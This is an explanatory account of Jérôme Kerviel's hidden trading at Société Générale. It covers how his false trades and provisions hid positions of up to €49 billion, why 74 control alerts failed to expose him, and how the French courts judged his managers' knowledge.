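In one example, Kerviel recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld, a German solar company, at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The two trades cancelled out, so the bank appeared to hold as many shares as before. But it also appeared to have lost €10 on each share, or about €22.7 million in total. He could set that false loss against a real gain of the same size.

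Société Générale's inspectors broke down the early 2007 results of Kerviel's main client-trading portfolio by month, and their breakdown shows how the entries worked together. The futures were on the DAX, an index of large German companies.

| | January 2007 | February 2007 | March 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real result on DAX futures | −€15.3m | +€42.4m | −€29.9m |
| False forward contracts | +€16.3m | −€21.4m | +€6.6m |
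| False SolarWorld trades | none | −€22.6m | +€22.6m |
| Result the portfolio showed | +€0.6m | +€1.0m | +€1.4m |

Warrants, cash entries and other small items account for the difference between the first three rows and the last. In February Kerviel had a large gain to hide, and the false loss on the SolarWorld trades offset about half of it. In March he had a large loss to hide. Deleting the SolarWorld trades removed the false loss from the books and improved the portfolio's March result by €22.6 million. Anyone who looked only at the last row would have seen a small profit that rose a little each month.

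The inspectors dated the SolarWorld trades to 1 March, but the loss already appears in February. The interim version of their findings, published with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008), shows the two trades on the books from 27 February to 25 March, which matches the monthly results.

The remaining false entries were provisions, which are adjustments to the value that the front-office system calculates. Trading assistants normally entered them to correct a bias in a pricing model, but the software did not stop traders from doing so. Ordinary provisions were for tens or hundreds of thousands of euros and rarely exceeded a million. The inspectors found nine false ones entered between July 2007 and January 2008, ranging from about €63 million to nearly €1.5 billion. Most lasted no more than a few days. A provision needed no counterparty, real or invented, so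 it was the quickest way to hide a profit.

### Why he cancelled the trades in time

A fictitious trade lowers the measured risk as soon as someone enters it, because the bank took its risk figures from the front office's record. The trouble comes later, when the back office asks the other party to confirm or when payment falls due. Each false entry therefore had a date by which Kerviel had to remove it, and he usually needed to put another in its place. In 2007 the bank's procedures left him these gaps:

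| False entry | Why no check came sooner | When a check came |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with an unnamed counterparty | It counted towards risk in the front-office system but did not reach the back-office systems or the accounts | When middle-office staff asked about the mismatch |
| Trade with ClickOptions, the bank's own subsidiary | Trades inside the group needed no confirmation | At the monthly comparison of the two companies' books |
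| Trade with a deferred start date | Firms customarily confirmed such trades late | Five days before the start date |
| Provision | Nobody checked provisions during the month | At the month end |

Kerviel hid his positions mainly with trades that named no counterparty. According to counts by Société Générale's inspectors, 743 of his 947 offsetting trades had a placeholder such as "pending" or "null" instead of the other party's name. Another 202 named counterparties inside the group, and only two named an outside bank. The placeholders had a legitimate purpose. Staff used "pending", for instance, when a new client was not yet in the database, and the software filled in "null" if they left the field empty. But a trade with no named counterparty could reduce a trader's measured risk by as much as a confirmed one, and no rule set a deadline for supplying the name.

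A deferred start gave Kerviel a more predictable delay. He typically set the start about 30 days ahead, so a false trade could stay in the records for about 25 days before anyone tried to confirm it. He could also use both gaps at once by recording a trade with a deferred start and ClickOptions as the other party.

The operations division had no check on cancelled or modified trades, so deleting a trade did not in itself raise questions. It also had no check on deferred starts, placeholder counterparties or provisions during the month. PwC's review of the bank's repairs lists a new check for each of these, and another to confirm trades within the group. The gaps were ordinary omissions, each simple enough for the bank to describe in one line once it knew about them, and Kerviel did not need to break into a system to exploit any of them.

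By May 2008, Société Générale's inspectors had found no case in which Kerviel used another person's login without that person's knowledge. In January the bank had said that he misappropriated colleagues' access codes to cancel some operations. The inspectors withdrew most of that claim in February. The bank's task force had suspected seven incidents of unwarranted access, but the inspectors concluded that the task force had misread the information.

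The inspectors wrote that Kerviel cancelled his provisions before the month-end check, but one of the nine, for €74.5 million, was in the system from 31 July to 1 August. They did not explain how it got past that check. Kerviel also missed some deadlines for false trades and then had to answer questions, which he sometimes did with forged e-mails.

### Who paid for the real trades

Leeson's main constraint was finding cash for margin, which he had to request. Kerviel never asked anyone for margin, because a back-office team paid each clearing house one sum a day for the whole bank. The team checked that the clearing house's claim matched the bank's own records, which it did because Kerviel's futures were real and correctly booked. The team had no instruction to ask which trader the money was for, or whether the amount made sense for someone who hedged turbo warrants.

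Société Générale's inspectors calculated that Kerviel's main trading account accounted for, on average, a quarter of the net deposits that Fimat, the group's brokerage subsidiary, required in Frankfurt after April 2007, and 60 per cent at one point in November. The bank met most of those deposits in bonds rather than cash. The inspectors could find no clear link between the bank's total payments to Fimat Frankfurt and the daily gains and losses on his futures until mid-January 2008.

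Société Générale's payment staff were independent of Kerviel, as they were supposed to be. This separation prevented him from taking the bank's money for himself, and the inspectors found no sign that he had taken any. It did not limit his bets, because the payment staff checked whether the bank owed the money, and it did.

### From €10 million to €49 billion

Kerviel took his first sizable hidden position, about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz, in July 2005. He began entering false trades at around the same time. By August 2006 his hidden share positions had reached about €140 million, according to Société Générale.

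Kerviel's positions became much larger in 2007. In late January, when his manager left and the bank did not immediately replace him, Kerviel began to build a short position in DAX futures, selling contracts he did not own so that he would gain if the index fell. The position was worth about €850 million on 24 January, €2.6 billion at the end of February, €5.6 billion a month later and €28 billion on 30 June. At that size, a 1 per cent rise in the index would lose the bank €280 million.

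The position peaked at more than €30 billion in July. He closed it in August and started building another in September. By 31 October he again had a short position of €30 billion, this time in futures on the DAX and on an index of large euro-area companies. He closed that position too, and on 31 December 2007 he had no hidden index futures left.

The false results show roughly when he had real gains and when he had real losses. Société Générale's interim report lists the opposite pairs by period. From late April to late June 2007 they showed an average false profit of €138 million, so he must have been hiding losses. From August to December they showed an average false loss of €442 million, so he was hiding gains.

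At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion and had no open bet on the indices. He could not report the money, because hedging turbo warrants does not earn that much and the figure would have revealed how much he had staked. He had eight false forwards with ClickOptions in the books, with a combined false loss close to the real profit. A control that searched only for concealed losses, like the ones Leeson had disguised as profits, would have missed these records.

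Kerviel let some of the profit show in his declared results. In December 2007 he moved €1.51 billion out of the portfolio where he had made it, but the false forwards that month cancelled only €1.47 billion. Société Générale's inspectors traced the remaining €39.3 million to another of his portfolios, where it covered losses of €36 million on shares. They could not say exactly how much of the €43 million he declared came from hidden positions, because he had mixed permitted and forbidden trades in the same accounts and moved results between them. They concluded that he stood to gain through his bonus. He had received €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got €300,000, according to Société Générale's interim report.

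Between 2 and 18 January 2008, Kerviel changed direction and bought index futures worth €49 billion, nearly 400 times his whole desk's limit. He stood to gain if share prices rose, but they fell. The bank discovered the position on the weekend of 19 and 20 January, after a query about one of his supposed counterparties, and sold it over the next three days. It kept its sales to about 8 per cent of trading in each index's futures, in markets that Société Générale called very unfavourable. The position lost €6.4 billion, about 13 per cent of its value.

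The €4.9 billion loss for which the case is known is the €6.4 billion lost in January 2008 minus the €1.5 billion gained in 2007. The entire January loss arose in about three weeks, on a position that did not exist at the new year. Kerviel had been making bets of a similar size, on and off, for more than six months, under controls that were no better than those in January, and for much of the autumn the market had moved in his favour.

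These position figures are among the most certain in the inspectors' report. For futures, the inspectors compared the front office's records with those of the depositary that held the contracts. The records matched fully for 31 December 2007, and the comparison for 18 January 2008 revealed 24 fictitious trades. The figures for Kerviel's share positions are less certain because the bank's share records generally had too many unexplained differences for the inspectors to make the same comparison.

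### The trading assistant

In February 2008 the inspectors reported no sign that anyone had helped Kerviel, but by May they had changed their minds about his trading assistant. The assistant was a middle-office agent from the operations division who both recorded Kerviel's trades and ran the first checks on them.

Seven of the nine false provisions went into the system under the assistant's login, each for more than €50 million. On the evening of 9 January 2008, Kerviel deleted the eight false forwards that were hiding his 2007 profit, because control staff were asking about them. He asked the assistant to post a provision in the morning to replace them, and the one the assistant entered on 10 January was the largest. Société Générale's inspectors had said in their interim report that Kerviel posted it himself.

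The assistant also entered 13 of the false share trades that hid Kerviel's results, and 102 trades with "null", "pending" or ClickOptions as the other party. Société Générale's inspectors said the assistant entered "almost 15%" of the fictitious trades, but those 115 trades are about 11 per cent of the 1,062 false trades they listed. They did not explain the difference.

Entries under his login are weak evidence that he understood the scheme, because recording trades for a trader was his job. The provisions are harder to explain as routine, because someone used to adjustments of a few hundred thousand euros would presumably notice one of €345 million. The inspectors also said he had obtained no valid explanation for the provisions he entered.

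The most damaging evidence against the assistant is an e-mail he sent to Kerviel on 31 December 2007, with a valuation of €1,464,129,513 in the subject line. When the inspectors reconstructed the hidden profit for that date, they got €1,487 million, less than 2 per cent higher. They argued that nobody could have calculated the assistant's figure without knowing about the fictitious trades. If they are right, he knew that the official results were false. The e-mail does not establish what he thought the trades were for, or whether he believed that Kerviel's managers had approved them. A conspirator would probably not have put the figure in a subject line on the bank's own e-mail system.

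Because of the criminal investigation, the inspectors never asked him about any of this, and they wrote that the courts would have to confirm any collusion. The report's case against him is therefore one side's interpretation of documents, written by a department of the bank that employed both men.

Kerviel could have made the entries without an accomplice. About nine in ten of the false trades came from someone other than the assistant, and the software allowed Kerviel to post provisions himself. The assistant's position in the operations division mattered more, because other departments went to the assistant first with questions about Kerviel's trades. In July 2007 the middle office asked him about a discrepancy between the front office's figures and the accounts. He asked Kerviel and passed the answer on unchanged, so the middle office received the trader's unverified explanation from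 a colleague outside the front office.

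## Why 74 alerts at Société Générale did not expose the trades

Control staff at Société Générale questioned Kerviel's transactions dozens of times before January 2008. He gave them an explanation or deleted the trade, and they dropped the matter. The bank's inspectors later listed these exchanges with their dates, the amounts and the reason each had failed to expose him. The list shows which controls detected something and what staff did next.

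### What the inspectors counted

Société Générale's inspectors defined an alert as any e-mail exchange about Kerviel's transactions that involved a control function and revealed an anomaly. They found 74 between June 2006 and January 2008. They established a direct link to the fraud in 39 of them. Another 25 had an indirect link, because the anomaly came from many trades, only a few of which were false. The inspectors established no link for the other 10.

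Sorted by the control that raised them, the alerts divide as follows.

| Control | Alerts | Direct link | Indirect link | No link | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits and stress tests | 25 | 2 | 18 | 5 | Staff blamed recurring problems in recording trades, notified Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Monthly differences between front office and accounts | 13 | 12 | 0 | 1 | Staff did not verify Kerviel's answers or corrections, even improbable ones; managers who heard of them did not react |
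| Front-to-back discrepancies | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | Staff followed a procedure that did not tell them to verify his answers or inform their superiors |
| Review of accounting balances | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | Staff checked only that management data explained the balances |
| Checks on trade entry | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | As for front-to-back discrepancies |
| Comparison of books within the group | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Accountants accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty, and told no superior |
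| Settlement | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | The back office accepted corrections without proof |
| Counterparty risk | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Risk staff passed the alert on; front-office support staff did not try to understand Kerviel's explanation |
| Reconciliation with the clearing broker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | The back office accepted an e-mail promising to cancel the trade |
| Broker commissions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Staff checked only that the fees matched the invoices |
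| Regulatory capital | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | This alert led to the discovery |

Market-risk staff raised 25 of the 74 alerts, but only two of the alerts directly linked to the fraud. About half of the 25 were routine lists of portfolios whose risk figures needed validating. On 24 October 2007 they told Kerviel's desk that shares he had held overnight had put it €10 million over its €125 million limit. A week later he held a €30 billion futures position, which his false trades kept out of the risk figures.

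Staff who compared two sets of records did much better, raising about three-quarters of the alerts with a direct link. Of those 39 alerts, 22 came between April and July 2007, while the hidden position grew from less than €6 billion to more than €30 billion.

The 74 alerts were not 74 separate chances to catch Kerviel, because the inspectors counted e-mail exchanges and one anomaly could produce several. In April 2007, for example, the middle office and the accountants both wrote about the same €95 million difference. For six of the 39 direct links, the inspectors' comments establish only that the transactions resembled Kerviel's techniques. Kerviel started one of the exchanges himself, in December 2007, when he asked the operations division why his broker commissions were so high. However, the inspectors left out queries that staff made only by telephone, and they did not read every mailbox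 for the whole period.

### How staff closed a query

In February 2007 the back office compared its records with those of Fimat's Frankfurt office and found a discrepancy over one of Kerviel's trades. A colleague in the middle office e-mailed to say that the trade would be cancelled, and the back office was satisfied. The trade was fictitious, so cancelling it removed the evidence along with the discrepancy. Cancelling it would have been right if someone had entered it by mistake.

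In most of the exchanges, staff noticed a difference, asked the trader or his assistant about it, received an explanation or a correction, and closed the query when the two records agreed. PwC concluded that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking that the explanation and the correction were true. Staff understood their job as making sure that transactions went through properly, and few of them were thinking about fraud.

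In spring 2007, queries reached senior managers without anyone making that second check. Of the €95 million difference in April, €88 million came from three DAX futures with no named counterparty and most of the rest from a forward contract with ClickOptions. The accountants asked the front office for proof and raised the matter at their accounts committee. Kerviel blamed warrants that had lapsed. In April and May the middle office reported these anomalies to the head of Delta One, who was two levels above Kerviel, and to that manager's superior. Kerviel's explanations were incoherent, but neither manager reacted. Also in May, a middle-office agent asked about a difference involving 74,000 DAX futures contracts, worth roughly €14 billion.

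That agent received four of the seven e-mails that Kerviel forged, two in May and two in July. So staff sometimes got documents as well as assurances, but they let Kerviel supply the documents. When the inspectors searched the bank's e-mail archive in 2008, they found no original for any of the seven.

The accountants who compared Société Générale's books with those of ClickOptions found increasingly large differences. In April 2007, Kerviel's forwards caused a difference of €7 million between the two companies' results. In May the difference was €242 million, and in June there were two, of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. By comparison, all of Delta One earned €159 million from trading that year. Each time, the accountants asked the operations division, as the procedure required, and learned that someone had entered the wrong counterparty. The procedure did not require them to tell a superior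 about large differences, and they did not report these.

Some staff repeatedly found anomalies in Kerviel's trades, but nobody had an overview of the different controls. One middle-office agent raised seven of the ten front-to-back alerts, one accountant raised four of the five about ClickOptions, and another raised six of the seven about accounting balances. These figures, from the list compiled by Société Générale's inspectors, only partly support the inspectors' argument that Kerviel varied his false trades so that he seldom had to deal with the same person.

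The Commission bancaire, then France's banking supervisor, made the same criticism when it fined the bank €4 million for weak controls. It found that the bank had no way to spot that one trader accounted for many anomalies (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008). Control teams were organised by product, so none could see all the open queries about a desk. The teams were also very busy processing transactions, and gave priority to clearing anomalies.

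The bank's inspectors found only three cases in which staff had broken a procedure that might have revealed the fraud. The Commission bancaire, the banking supervisor, judged the staff more harshly. It found that they had not investigated the 2007 discrepancies deeply enough, given the flaws and gaps in Kerviel's answers. Both findings can be right, because the inspectors asked whether staff had followed the rules, and the rules did not require staff to doubt a trader.

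PwC relied on the inspectors' work, so its agreement with them adds little. The Commission bancaire's findings carry more weight because it sent its own team into the bank on 25 January 2008. But it also had some stake in the outcome, because it had carried out 17 inspections at Société Générale in 2006 and 2007, according to *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008), the finance minister's account of the affair.

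### Hindsight and false alarms

The inspectors compiled their list by searching for Kerviel's transactions after they knew what he had done. They did not count the queries that the same staff sent to other traders, so nobody can say how often an alert of a given kind pointed to fraud. The 74 alerts came from eleven controls over twenty months, an average of fewer than four a month. Kerviel's total would have looked normal if ordinary traders on busy desks also drew three or four a month, but it should have stood out if most drew one or two a year. Market-risk staff habitually blamed recording problems, which suggests that such problems were common.

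Staff had less excuse for overlooking the amounts than the number of alerts. An accountant did not need statistics on other traders to see that a €1.1 billion difference was worth a call to a superior. But this is easier to see in hindsight. A misplaced digit can also produce an enormous figure, and staff who are used to typing errors may find a huge number less alarming than a moderately large one. In January 2008, for example, risk staff suspected a mistake because the amount was so big.

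The nearest thing to a count of false alarms comes from a search the inspectors made after the discovery. They searched the bank's trading in Europe, the Americas and Asia for signs of Kerviel's techniques, such as deferred-start trades that were later cancelled, and for warning signs such as untaken holidays and sudden growth in profits. The search identified 315 people whose profiles needed examination. After interviews and checks on their trades, Société Générale concluded that none had used Kerviel's methods.

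The inspectors designed their search with full knowledge of the fraud, and it produced 315 leads but no second fraud of the same type. They presumably searched broadly after the bank lost €4.9 billion, and a routine control could be narrower. But when the bank introduced a narrower control, a check on deferred-start trades, PwC found that it also flagged routine transactions, which made it a burden to operate. Investigating every anomaly as a possible fraud in 2007 would have taken many more people than the control teams had, and they were already short of staff.

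### Checks that nobody had to make

The bank lacked some useful checks that would have needed little judgment. The inspectors thought a control on cancelled trades, deferred start dates or unnamed counterparties would probably have revealed the fraud.

Société Générale's internal auditors had already recommended tighter procedures for confirming, changing and cancelling trades, according to the Commission bancaire, but the bank was slow to act because it underestimated the dangers of activities with little market risk. It also created another gap in 2006, when it automated its monthly check of provisions and stopped checking them daily.

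The bank also had no control over positions with a large nominal value, meaning the full value of the contracts before any offsetting. Suppose a trader has really sold futures worth €30 billion and enters a false purchase of the same amount. His recorded net position is zero, but his recorded gross position, purchases plus sales, is €60 billion. Each false trade that lowers the net figure raises the gross one, so he cannot use false trades to stay within limits on both.

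Société Générale told the supervisor that limits on net positions were a suitable way to monitor market risk. The Commission bancaire replied that such limits could not identify very large transactions, which committed the bank whether or not other positions offset them. A revision of the bank's trading handbook, dated January 2008, included an instruction for desk managers to check both net and gross positions every day, but the bank had not yet circulated the revision when the fraud came to light.

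A gross limit of several billion euros would not have restricted Kerviel's authorised arbitrage, because his desk's trades in rival banks' turbos required futures worth €916 million in total from July to December 2007.

The margin data were harder for Kerviel to falsify than anything in the front office's system, because they came from the clearing broker, Fimat. Each day Fimat sent a statement of the deposits it required, broken down by account. One of these accounts served only the unit in which Kerviel booked most of his trades. The middle-office team's job was to supply enough securities to cover the total deposit. It never analysed the breakdown and did not know whose account this was.

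In January 2008 Kerviel's purchases pushed the deposits up so fast that the bank ran out of suitable bonds to pledge. Between 1 and 18 January the back office paid more than €500 million in cash on five occasions to make up the difference. It had made one such payment in all of 2007. Staff did not report these payments because no procedure set a threshold above which they had to.

A monthly spreadsheet divided the cost of the deposits among the trading units. It went only to the head of trading, who was five levels above Kerviel and too senior to study it line by line. Kerviel's own manager and the head of Delta One did not receive it, though they might have recognised that the share charged to Kerviel's unit was absurd for a trader in turbo warrants.

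Kerviel's manager received a daily file of each unit's cash balance. In June and July 2007 Kerviel's main unit needed about €1 billion on average, and at the end of December it had a surplus of €1.3 billion. A unit that did similar business in Germany ran an average deficit of €110 million. On 31 July the division's treasurer told the head of Delta One about two loans of €500 million to Kerviel's unit. He asked Kerviel only whether the loans needed renewing. Kerviel said they did not, because a client had repaid a product.

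Société Générale's inspectors cautioned that these balances were hard to interpret. The balances mixed trading gains with loans and share purchases, and several other Delta One units had balances above €1.3 billion for legitimate reasons. To interpret Kerviel's balance, a reader had to know what his job should have required, and a manager might be expected to know that.

### Managers who left the answers to the trader

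From 12 January to 1 April 2007 Kerviel had no effective first-level supervisor. His manager had resigned, and the head of Delta One arranged no temporary cover. The desk's most senior trader signed off most of the monthly results without really checking them, and in March Kerviel signed off the results of his own main unit. His hidden positions first ran into billions during these months.

The successor who arrived in April had worked on structured transactions and had no specific knowledge of trading. He checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, and the false trades usually kept it there. He did not regularly consult the software that explained each day's profit or the database of the day's trades. The inspectors believed that doing so would have allowed him to detect the fraud. The head of Delta One knew he was inexperienced but gave him no written instructions until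 November 2007.

This manager told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions from him or the control functions. The control staff put their questions to Kerviel, so both they and the manager relied on the trader they were supposed to check.

Supervision was also weak before the vacancy. In July 2005 the previous manager found that Kerviel was holding about €10 million of Allianz shares overnight without a hedge. The manager reprimanded him informally but missed the false trades that came with the position. He also tolerated Kerviel's bets on the market's direction during the day, which were not part of Kerviel's job. The inspectors' account of this supervision does not include the manager's side.

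It also suited the bank to find a weak junior manager at fault, but the inspectors criticised more senior people too. Kerviel's declared profits were six times higher in 2007 than in 2006 and made up 59 per cent of his desk's earnings, yet none of the four managers above him asked for a detailed examination of how he had made them. PwC took a broader view and described a front office intent on growth and control functions too weak to challenge it.

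Holidays could also have exposed the trades. A trader who has to keep replacing false entries before they expire cannot easily go away for two weeks, because a colleague would have to run his positions and answer his queries. The bank had a rule about taking leave, but the Commission bancaire found that Kerviel's managers did not enforce it. The head of Delta One raised the matter formally four times, in February and November 2007 and in two annual appraisals. Kerviel referred to his father's death, and the manager accepted this explanation, which was hard to challenge and probably more effective than a technical one.

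The bank handled warnings from outside in much the same way. In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel traded DAX futures, sent the bank two letters about his activity. Among other things, it asked about purchases of 6,000 DAX contracts in two hours, worth almost €1.2 billion, or nearly ten times his desk's limit. The compliance department got explanations from Kerviel and sent them to his manager as a check, but the manager did not react.

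The reply to Eurex did not fully answer the exchange's questions and contradicted what it had said about the direction of the positions. According to Société Générale's inspectors, Eurex had got the direction wrong, which may have made its concerns easier to dismiss. On 10 December the compliance department sent its second reply and offered a conference call to settle any remaining questions, but Eurex did not take up the offer. At Barings, a regional manager had let Leeson draft the answer to the Singapore exchange. Société Générale had a separate department for such letters, but the substance of its answers still came from Kerviel.

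In November, one of Fimat's desks was earning much more from Kerviel's orders, and Fimat staff began an internal investigation into whether the trades complied with the rules. They suggested contacting Société Générale about the growth in volume, but Fimat's management thought this premature until the investigation was complete. The investigation was still unfinished when the bank discovered the fraud.

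Anyone who had followed up these warnings properly in late November would have found a large hidden profit and a position that Kerviel was closing. The bank would have faced an embarrassing scandal but made money on the trades.

### How a capital calculation exposed him

At the end of December Kerviel was using eight false forwards with ClickOptions to hide his profit. Differences between the two companies' books would have raised questions when the accountants closed the year. According to the *Rapport au Premier ministre*, he avoided those questions by moving the forwards to an outside counterparty. On 2 and 3 January 2008 he had the counterparty's name changed to that of a small broker, and supplied a forged document to support the change.

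Kerviel's switch to an outside broker created a new problem for him, because the eight forwards would now appear in the risk staff's daily report. The staff calculated how much the bank would lose if each outside counterparty failed to pay, but counted no such risk on trades within the group. After two failed data transfers, the forwards appeared on Monday 7 January as a €2.3 billion exposure to the broker.

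On 8 January the risk staff passed the query to a support team in the front office. An agent there asked Kerviel, who said he owed the counterparty money after some late paperwork on options and that the deal would be "rebooked asap". The agent later admitted not understanding this explanation. The next day a colleague asked Kerviel twice to fix the problem, and that evening Kerviel deleted the forwards. On 10 January the exposure disappeared from the report, the support team confirmed the problem was solved, and the risk staff closed the matter.

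Until then the episode had gone like the others. But on the morning of 8 January, the back office had sent a file of trades to the accountants who worked out how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks. When Kerviel deleted the forwards the next day, he could not delete anything from the accountants' copy.

On 15 January the accountants calculated that the eight trades added about €3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital supervisors require. One of the accountants asked the support team about the trades and learned that Kerviel had cancelled them. The cancellation would normally have closed the query, but the accountants were preparing the year-end figures and still had to decide how to treat trades dated before 31 December. Kerviel offered an explanation and falsely claimed that another accounting team had approved the treatment. The accountant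 did not understand the explanation and took it to a manager.

On 16 January another accountant asked the operations division to investigate, and nine minutes later he received a reply that everything was fine. He later called his request "an excess of zealousness" because the middle office had already verified the trades. The middle office had used documents that Kerviel had forged.

Kerviel had learned that the capital charge was so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with the broker. Such an agreement requires each side to post security against what it owes. At a meeting on 17 January he changed his story and said that the true counterparty was another bank, which cut the charge to about €390 million. The accountants asked him for a signed contract or a document that the legal department had approved. They were still trying to establish how to treat the trades and were not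 checking whether the trades existed.

On Friday 18 January they alerted the front office. An employee there was surprised by the size of the trades and that the counterparty was a broker, and went to see Kerviel in person. Kerviel's answers were unclear, so the employee kept asking, and a colleague joined him. Just before one o'clock Kerviel sent a forged e-mail in the name of the other bank. That evening a Delta One manager offered to phone his contact at that bank the next day, a man he knew personally, according to Société Générale's interim report. Saturday's check showed that the trades were fictitious, and by early afternoon on Sunday 20 January Société Générale knew the full size of the position.

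Somebody could have made that call six months earlier. In July 2007 risk staff reported that exposure to one outside bank had exceeded its limit of $1,230 million, and that Kerviel accounted for $760 million of the exposure. His trades were false. The inspectors use the same code number for this bank as for the one whose employee took the call in January. For most of the other alerts, staff had nobody outside the group to telephone, because the trades named a placeholder or ClickOptions as the other party. Staff would have had to ask Kerviel who the real other party was, and refuse to count the trade until that party confirmed it.

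## What the courts decided about who knew and who was at fault

Société Générale's managers received e-mails, cash figures and letters from an exchange that could have led them to Kerviel's positions. Lawyers argued for more than a decade over whether the managers had missed what these meant or preferred to ignore them. The dispute matters for separation of duties because a control that brings a trade to a manager's attention is useless if he already knows about the trade and doesn't mind.

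Societe Generale said it "was betrayed by Jérôme Kerviel" in *Kerviel case* (2016), a statement of its position. The bank admitted weaknesses in its controls but said they had failed because of his lies and forgeries. Kerviel said his superiors knew and let him continue because he was making money. TheJournal.ie (2014) reported that his lawyer, David Koubbi, promised to show that "the so-called Kerviel case was in fact the Societe Generale case". It is also possible that the managers did not know but had stopped looking. That explanation suited neither side, because it would not have acquitted Kerviel and would have made the bank partly responsible for its own loss.

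### The convictions of 2010 and 2012

A Paris criminal court convicted Kerviel on 5 October 2010, and the city's appeal court, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2012), upheld the verdict. He was guilty of breach of trust for using the bank's money and trading systems outside his mandate. He was also guilty of fraudulently entering false trades and provisions in a computer system, and of forging and using seven e-mails. The sentence was five years in prison, two of them suspended, and a permanent ban on working in the financial markets. Both courts also ordered him to pay the bank its entire loss, €4,915,610,154.

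The breach of trust charge against Kerviel depended partly on what his managers knew, because under French law an employer who knows how an employee is using its property, and allows it, is not a victim of this offence. Kerviel's lawyers argued that the charge should fail even if the bank only should have known. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2014), rejected this argument and upheld the conviction, because the appeal judges had found that the bank did not know and that Kerviel had hidden his trades from it.

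Only Kerviel stood trial. Investigating magistrates placed his trading assistant under formal investigation in 2008 but did not send him to court. The assistant always said that he knew nothing of the unhedged positions, and that committing billions of euros seemed inconceivable to him. Kerviel told investigators that the assistant had acted only on his instructions, but that he must have realised the false trades with ClickOptions were meant to hide open positions. The appeal court called Kerviel the sole designer and perpetrator of the fraud. As a result, no court tested any public explanation of the assistant's e-mail of 31 December 2007, which gave a nearly exact figure for the hidden profit.

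### The evidence that managers knew

Kerviel's defence changed over time, which hurt him. According to the appeal judges, whose reasoning the Cour de cassation reproduced, he first admitted that the bank knew nothing of his positions. He then said it must have known about them, and named three managers. Later he said these managers had known and let him continue. At the appeal in 2012 he claimed for the first time that the whole hierarchy and all the control departments had known.

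Kerviel argued that anyone could find his trades "in three clicks" in the front-office system. His direct manager had access to it but testified that he did not know how to use it, having had two hours' training, and that he relied on daily summaries of risk and profit. Kerviel's false trades had distorted both. A bank representative said Kerviel's portfolio contained about 500,000 transactions, and a technology manager said users could find anything in the system if they knew what to look for. The judges accepted that the manager had not seen the trades. His testimony is believable because it is embarrassing to him, but by his own account he could not have done his job as a supervisor.

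An e-mail of 16 April 2007 looks worse for the managers. A member of the control staff told the head of Delta One and his superior that some of Kerviel's futures and forwards were "fictitious operations". The defence treated this as proof that the bank knew. The judges replied that Kerviel had persuaded her that the software could not value warrants that expired at the end of a month. He had altered the details of warrants in the system and forged e-mails to support the story. She therefore thought the entries corrected a flaw in the software, and by "fictitious" she meant a bookkeeping adjustment. The judges' account of what she meant is convincing, but it does less to excuse two senior managers who read about fictitious trades and differences of tens of millions of euros and did not ask to see the calculation.

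In January 2008 Kerviel's manager noticed that his unit had about €1.4 billion in surplus cash. He asked Kerviel to lend it out but did not ask where it had come from. Kerviel said he concluded from this that his manager knew it was trading profit. The judges found that implausible. Control staff were by then asking about the false forwards that had hidden the profit, and if his manager had known about it, Kerviel would have had every reason to discuss it with him openly, which he never claimed to have done.

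Kerviel's own words were the strongest evidence against him. He told the investigating magistrate that if he had not hidden his position, "they would probably have made me cut it". He also messaged a friend while the exchange Eurex was questioning the bank about his trades. On 28 November 2007 he wrote that he did not want Eurex to bring up his position of 250,000 contracts. Two weeks later, when the friend suggested a holiday, he answered, "yes, in jail". He wrote these messages before he needed a defence, and they are hard to reconcile with a belief that his superiors approved.

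Some of the judges' other reasons are weaker. They noted that the bank had planned to give Kerviel only half of the €600,000 bonus he requested for 2007, which would have been ungrateful if it knew he had earned €1.4 billion. But managers who were secretly tolerating his trades could hardly have paid him openly for a profit that was not in the accounts. The judges also thought it inconceivable that the bank would let an employee risk all its capital, or run up the unrealised loss of about €2.5 billion he had in June 2007. That is persuasive about the bank's leaders, but a middle manager who discovered such a loss might have kept quiet to save his job, as Kerviel suggested. Kerviel's own manager replied that he had arrived only in April, when the loss was far smaller, and had no reason to accept a post that would make him answerable for it.

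Kerviel's managers tolerated smaller bets on the market's direction as long as he closed them the same day. Colleagues had seen him trade 200 or 300 DAX futures at a time on another trader's system, once with his manager present. Kerviel said he did not hide intraday positions of up to about €50 million from his superiors, but told nobody about some twenty others that reached at least €600 million. The court considered this tolerance limited and no excuse for holding billions overnight. But it made his later profits easier to explain. When his manager had to account for Kerviel's unusually high earnings, he cited intraday trading as one source.

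Admitting that they knew would have exposed the managers to prosecution and undermined the bank's case. Most of Kerviel's line managers left the bank, and Société Générale said that it had dismissed some of them for failing to carry out controls, not because they knew. It settled with one who had sued, paying what it said a labour court might have awarded. Kerviel filed a complaint accusing the bank of tampering with witnesses, which it denied. The managers' denials alone would therefore be weak evidence, but they match what Kerviel himself said in 2008.

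### The plot theory and the investigator's doubts

On appeal, Kerviel's lawyers claimed that the bank had used him since 2006 to disguise its losses on American mortgages. A witness from Fimat, the group's broker, had seen an account with trades that mirrored Kerviel's and took this as a sign that another desk was secretly hedging his positions. The bank produced documents showing that the account belonged to the trader who had sold off Kerviel's position after the bank discovered it, and the witness admitted that he had not known this. The judges added that the supposed plot would have worked only if Kerviel lost money, which nobody could have guaranteed.

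The defence did establish that the bank had made false entries of its own. While it was selling the position between 21 and 23 January 2008, the bank left Kerviel's false trades in its systems. Each evening a member of a small team entered a fictitious trade to offset the day's sales, so that other employees would notice nothing. The trader doing the selling did not know the size or origin of what he was selling. The appeal court accepted that the bank needed secrecy to prevent others from trading against it, and found no evidence that it made such entries routinely. The episode still shows how well Kerviel's method worked, because the bank used much the same technique to hide a position of up to €50 billion from most of its staff for three days.

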